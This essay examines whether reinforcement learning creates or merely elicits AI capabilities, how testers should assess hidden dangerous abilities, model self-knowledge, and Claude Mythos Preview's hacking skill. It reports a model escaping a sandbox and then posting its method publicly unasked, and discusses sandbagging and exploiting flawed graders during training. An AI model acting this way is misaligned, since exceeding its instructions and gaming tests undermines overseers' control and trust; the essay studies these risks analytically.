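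Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A 80 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 3.5 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only A. Yue and colleagues observed this pattern during training, when a model's score with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while its score with 256 attempts fell.

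Some mathematics problems have short numerical answers that a base model could guess by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had reasoned correctly at least once for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with correct reasoning for 23. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

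By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, but that the reinforcement learning they studied did not.

### Getting the answers without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's good answers more common, there should be another way to get them from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a way that uses only the probabilities the model itself assigns, with no training, demonstrations or checker.

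They sample whole answers in proportion to *p*^α, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to an answer and α is greater than 1. This makes likely answers more common and unlikely ones rarer.

People already do something similar one token at a time, by making the most likely next token even more likely, but the result can be different. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One starts with token A and has a probability of 44 percent, and the other two start with token B and have a probability of 28 percent each. The model starts with B 56 percent of the time, and if we square the probabilities of the first token, this rises to 62 percent. But if we square the probabilities of whole answers, the answer that starts with A gets 0.44² = 0.194, and the other two together get 2 × 0.28² = 0.157, so the model now starts with A 55 percent of the time. Karan and Du think this helps with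 reasoning because it avoids first steps that look promising but don't lead to any especially likely answer.

There are too many possible answers to list them all and square each one's probability, so the program approximates the result. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It always keeps the new version if that scores better than the old one by a formula based on *p*^α, and sometimes keeps it even if it scores worse. After repeating this several times, it moves on to the next part of the answer.

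With three small models, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes did better on programming and science questions, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. Its answers also stayed more varied, so it did much better than reinforcement learning when given several attempts.

A base model needs some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Maisy has no reason to prefer 448-961-5237 to any other number, but the base models' probabilities did favor good answers, at least on these tasks. A program could use those probabilities without knowing any mathematics. That is more like having the combination on a piece of paper in your pocket, though using the probabilities takes some extra computing power.

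*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a smaller example of a base model that could already produce the right answers. The model got 29 grade-school mathematics problems wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers drew 64 random answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5 percent of its answers were right. Much of what the model learned from a short period of training was how to format its answers. But accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent when the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, and they think part of this gain was a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

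### When sharper skills become new ones

Other researchers think reinforcement learning does add abilities. *KARL* (2026) describes an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability. Suppose training raised the chance of solving some problem from 5 percent to 40 percent. The trained model would then have a 64 percent chance of solving it within two attempts, while the base model would have only a 56 percent chance within sixteen. Yet by Yue and colleagues' standard, the base model could already solve the problem, because it would almost certainly succeed within a few hundred attempts.

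A better argument comes from tasks with many steps. Suppose a problem takes thirty steps and a base model gets each of them right half the time, so its chance of getting all thirty right is about one in a billion. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to about 4 percent. The base model could already do each step fairly often, but in practice it could never have solved the problem, and the trained model can. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small tasks and thereby creates long chains of reasoning that the base model didn't have.

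A model may also have to learn how to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models to compute two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. The models never saw examples of *f*(*g*(*x*)), where you apply *f* to the result of *g*. Reinforcement learning could teach them to do this, and they could then combine functions in new settings. It seems wrong to say that they had this ability all along just because they had both of its parts. Somebody who can juggle and ride a unicycle may still need months of practice to do both at once.

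There is a limit to what reinforcement learning can add by itself, because a model that never produces a right answer never gets a reward to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which surveys the dispute and calls it unresolved, reports a formal proof of this for one family of training methods. The locked model that produced random tokens failed for the same reason. But a model could start with easier problems and become good enough at them to have some chance with harder ones that it had no chance of solving at the start of training.

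So the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues make a good case that the training they studied mostly brought out answers that the base models could already produce within a practical number of attempts. But this may not be true of all reinforcement learning. They mainly studied fairly small models trained on school and competition mathematics, and they suggested that larger-scale training, or training on tasks with many rounds of interaction, might do more. Companies have since moved in that direction. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Anthropic was using thousands of different training environments by late 2026.

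### What should testers assume?

When a test fails to draw a dangerous ability out of an AI model, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a model gives correct instructions for something dangerous in 0.5 percent of its answers. A tester who draws 100 answers has a 61 percent chance of seeing no correct ones, but a criminal who draws 1,000 answers and can tell which ones work has a 99 percent chance of getting correct instructions. These figures assume that both use the same prompt, and the criminal may find a better one.

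Testers also have to consider what other people will be able to do to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability covers only what prompts can bring out. That makes sense if users can only send the model prompts. But if the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, so a skill that ten demonstrations would unlock is available to anyone who has them. Publishing the parameters therefore gives the company more to worry about, even though the model is the same.

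For this reason, AI companies have included fine-tuning in their tests. In 2024, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model for some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their results weaken the conclusions from such a test, because training on a weaker model's answers often left much of a hidden skill locked.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks companies with the most capable models to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for serious risks, and to try at least as hard as the people who might realistically misuse the model. This seems like the right standard. It stops a company from treating a low-effort test as evidence of safety, but doesn't require the company to find everything a model could conceivably do, which would be impossible.

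A recent dispute about how to slow AI development raises the same issue. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies could agree not to go past certain limits until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would miss whatever that training adds or brings out.

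Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that a third model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

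Whether that would have been a mistake depends partly on how much reinforcement learning brings out capabilities a model already has and how much it adds new ones. If it mostly brings out existing capabilities, GPT-4.5 may have had more latent capability than o3, and stopping GPT-4.5 first would have made some sense. But o3 could do more when people used it. Kaplan proposes tracking models' capabilities after all their training, their pretraining loss, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

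## Can an AI model hold power it has not discovered?

A model's developers, its users, or the model itself may be unaware of something the model can do, even when the other two know about it.

Users may find skills that the developers missed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organizations. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model is probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the software in medical devices and industrial control systems. But an attacker who knew that software well could use the model to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers don't know how to audit. The attacker and the model could then do something together that Anthropic doesn't know about, even if neither could do it alone.

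A model may also have information about its skills that nobody else has. Researchers worry about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. A model that does this has information about the skill it is concealing. But a skill can also be hidden without the model concealing it. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, for example, needed no information about their own skills to perform badly without the password.

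Sandbagging to hit a specific score takes a lot of self-knowledge. Suppose a model wants to get 50 out of 100 questions right. It expects to get 90 right if it tries, so it deliberately fails 40 of those. If it could have got only 60 of the 90 right, and can't tell which, it will score about 33. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, think that the models they tested would undershoot badly for this reason and that testers would probably notice. A model that only wanted to look incompetent, though, could fail every question.

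### How well do models predict their own success?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Researchers who later studied longer tasks have mostly found that models overestimate how well they will do.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming problems before they tried it. Every model was overconfident, but most tended to give higher estimates for the problems they could solve than for those they couldn't.

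In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for solving the problem and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began turning down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly nothing. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

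In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder programming tasks, which typically involved changing several files. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
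| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. Seeing the solution didn't seem to help. The models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they made their estimates before work started, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

Dotty wrongly believes that she can't leave her room, and a model can likewise doubt that it can do something it can in fact do. Kaddour and colleagues found that this was fairly rare. When an attempt succeeded, only 11 percent of the models' predictions had put the chance of success below 30 percent. Overconfidence, the opposite mistake, showed up in the failed attempts, where 62 percent of the predictions had put the chance of success at 70 percent or more.

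But these experiments can't detect unawareness, like that of the woman who has never thought of applying for a British passport. If we ask a model how likely it is to fix a certain bug, it has to consider fixing the bug, so we can't learn from its answer whether it would have come up with the idea itself.

Developers could try training models to judge their own abilities more accurately. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that this training may change the ability the model is learning to judge, because the same model judges the problems and solves them. They therefore compared each model's judgments with what it could do after the training. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of accurate judgment and preserved problem-solving ability.

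### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 percent on average. A model that always predicts success will never overlook an ability, but it would be strange to say that it knows what it can do.

We could require the model's estimates to be high for what it can do and low for what it can't. *Self-modeling* tests measure this kind of accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes one in which researchers ask a model whether a certain edit to a question would change its answer, then make the edit and check. But a model could do well on such tests by knowing how AI models usually behave, without any information specific to itself.

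*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behavior in nine sets of tests, which covered such things as bias, lying under pressure, and ability. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The latest and largest models were no better at predicting their own behavior than smaller ones.

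On the tests of ability, the correlation was 0.43 when the question was about the model itself and 0.40 when it was about AI in general. Self-knowledge could add little here, because subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others.

I think a model can learn about its own abilities from what it knows about AI in general. People learn what they can do partly by watching others who are like them, and we don't usually deny that this gives them knowledge of their own abilities. But such evidence doesn't reveal anything unusual about the individual. A model whose picture of AI comes from text about earlier models should be least likely to recognize an ability that no earlier model had.

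Some evidence also suggests that models can learn about themselves more directly. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behavior, and they did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular traits and tested whether the models could describe those traits. They concluded, in the subtitle of their 2025 paper *Tell Me About Yourself*, that models "are aware of their learned behaviors". Blandfort and Pawar also found that training could improve a model's predictions about itself, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of behavior, and the training changed the behavior being predicted.

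Knowledge should also affect what the model does. In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's contract experiment, the models used their estimates to decide whether to accept contracts. But in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an AI agent identified 54 of 64 obstacles that researchers had built into its tasks, while only 26 cases met a stricter standard that also covered how it acted.

It seems reasonable to say that a model knows it can do something if its estimate of that ability is right for good reasons and guides its choices. This doesn't require the model to be conscious. By this standard, models probably know about many of their ordinary abilities, but they could easily not know about one that is new or that nobody has asked about.

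### The capability overhang

Some people believe that AI models can already do much more than anyone has found. Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, made an early version of this claim in *Import AI 321*, just after OpenAI announced GPT-4. He wrote that the model had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. According to Clark, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew all the ways people might misuse it either. People would find out what it could do over the coming years through "collective discovery".

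We can state the argument like this:

1. Training gives a model many skills that its developers didn't specifically aim for.
2. People have tried only a small part of what they could ask the model to do.
3. So the model can probably do things that nobody has seen it do.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defends a claim like the first premise, citing Yue and colleagues among others, and concludes that further training of a base model "does not add much". A weaker claim is enough for the argument. The second premise is hard to deny, because there are so many things people could ask a model.

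However, the argument doesn't establish how large the overhang is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* points out that people who tried to get more out of existing models by building better software around them gained little compared with waiting six months for companies to train the models better. If the right software could have brought out a great deal of skill, they should have gained more. The commenter also thinks the rise of reasoning models shows that there was an overhang that further training could bring out, but isn't sure how much of it is left.

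### Did anyone train Mythos to hack?

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws seems like a good example of a skill that nobody planned. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to do this. They think the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, since much of what helps a model fix a flaw also helps it attack one.

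Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports early signs during training that the model would be very capable in general. The company was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking the model's behavior before making it widely available to staff on February 24. But Anthropic learned how good the model was at hacking by testing it.

The improvement was largest in writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern was that the model could also put the pieces together into a complete attack.

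Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished exploiting flaws from finding them. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured exploiting, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic was giving organizations up to $100 million worth of free use to look for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones if somebody had spent as much on them. The startup AISLE says even some small models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In the code of curl, a widely used program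 that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's accounts are compatible. Together they suggest that the skill at writing exploits was mostly new, while some of the skill at finding flaws may have gone unnoticed in earlier models until somebody paid for a thorough search. If so, finding flaws is the better example of a capability overhang. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't settle the matter.

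The full search also cost much more than its luckiest run. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic did about a thousand runs, for nearly $20,000 in total, and couldn't have known which of them would succeed. The $50 figure leaves out the other runs, just as the five seconds it would take Maisy to look under the right drawer leaves out the time she might spend looking under the others.

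Even after this testing, nobody knew exactly how much the model could do. Outside testers limited how much text it could produce in each attempt, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. Anthropic therefore described the testers' results as lower bounds on the model's abilities.

### From a skill to power

The overhang argument concludes that models have undiscovered skills, but a skill isn't always enough for power.

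A model needs an opportunity to use its skill. Skill at exploiting flaws, for example, is useless against a program that has none. Mythos Preview had plenty of opportunities, since it found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But an early version failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs safely.

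To hold power, a model also needs access to the systems it could affect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in which testers connect a model to a network and give it an objective. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, called Cooling Tower, in three out of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Without the network connection, Mythos Preview would have kept its general ability, as a tennis player does without a racket, but it could only have described an attack.

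There must also be a goal that the ability serves. Carlini and colleagues say the model finds and exploits flaws "when directed by a user to do so", and Anthropic believes the model has no significant coherent goals that conflict with the company's intentions. If that's right, the power seems to belong mainly to the user. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a computer remotely, and by the next morning they had one that worked. Before they thought of asking, these engineers were much like Nora, who could have replaced the ferry company's board by filling in a form.

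But even without hostile goals, a model can use its skills in ways nobody wanted. In one test, Anthropic told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

Finally, there must be some way to discover the ability. This was easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers gave it a program and a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where there might be flaws, and ran the program to check. It passes the test we applied to Dotty and Maisy for many flaws, because it would succeed in time if it had the goal and knew it could be achieved, but nobody told it how.

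A model would fail this test if its skill appeared only after another round of training and it had no way to arrange that training. In that case, the power seems to belong to whoever can train the model.

### Options that a planner doesn't consider

Suppose a model does have goals of its own and could achieve them by hacking, but has never considered hacking. One might argue that the ability makes no difference, because a planner can choose only from the options it has thought of.

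The contract experiment shows how this would work. If a model gives itself a probability *p* of solving a problem, it expects to earn

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) dollars

by accepting the contract. Suppose it would certainly succeed but puts its chance at 30 percent. It then expects to lose 40 cents, so it turns down a dollar it was sure to earn. If it doesn't think of an option at all, it won't even estimate the chance. So however useful an ability might be, it can't attract a planner that hasn't recognized it.

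This seems right about a single choice between known options, but one of those options may be to look for others. When Mythos Preview starts examining a program, it doesn't yet represent the exploit it will eventually write. It only has to represent looking for a flaw, which is enough for the same reason that Maisy can open the safe if she knows the combination is in her pocket. A model that has read about hacking during training already has the information that software contains flaws and that people exploit them. The argument is therefore more reassuring about skills that nobody has ever described than about skills like hacking.

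The argument also depends on a model doing only what it has planned to do, but reinforcement learning makes successful actions more common whether or not the model considered them beforehand. Suppose a model takes an odd action by chance once in every thousand attempts, and the action works so well that each round of training doubles the odds that the model will take it again. The odds start at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, so the model takes the action more than half the time, although it may never have represented the action as a way of achieving anything.

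Something like this might have happened with Mythos Preview. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the pseudonymous commentator uberdavid points out that companies train models on huge numbers of programming tasks graded by other programs. If a grading program has a flaw, a model that stumbles on a way to exploit it will get a high score, and the training will reinforce what it did. Repeated often enough, this could teach a model to look for flaws without anybody intending it. This is only a conjecture about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's explanation is that the skill came from general improvements, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, but both are consistent with its statement that it didn't explicitly train the model to hack.

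An ability can have serious effects before the model recognizes it, so we have reason to guard against it, as we would with a child who finds a loaded gun. It is less clear that the model has power over those effects. If it has only acquired a habit of exploiting graders, it will exploit them whether or not that serves its goals. It would then fail Abizadeh's test, which requires that the outcome depend on what the agent favors.

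But the habit may not stay unrecognized for long. When a model works on a long task, the text it works from usually includes a record of what it has done. If it breaks through a restriction by accident, it can read that it did so and may consider doing it again on purpose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 changed which contracts it accepted after seeing a handful of results, so a planner may need to discover an ability by accident only once before it can plan with it.
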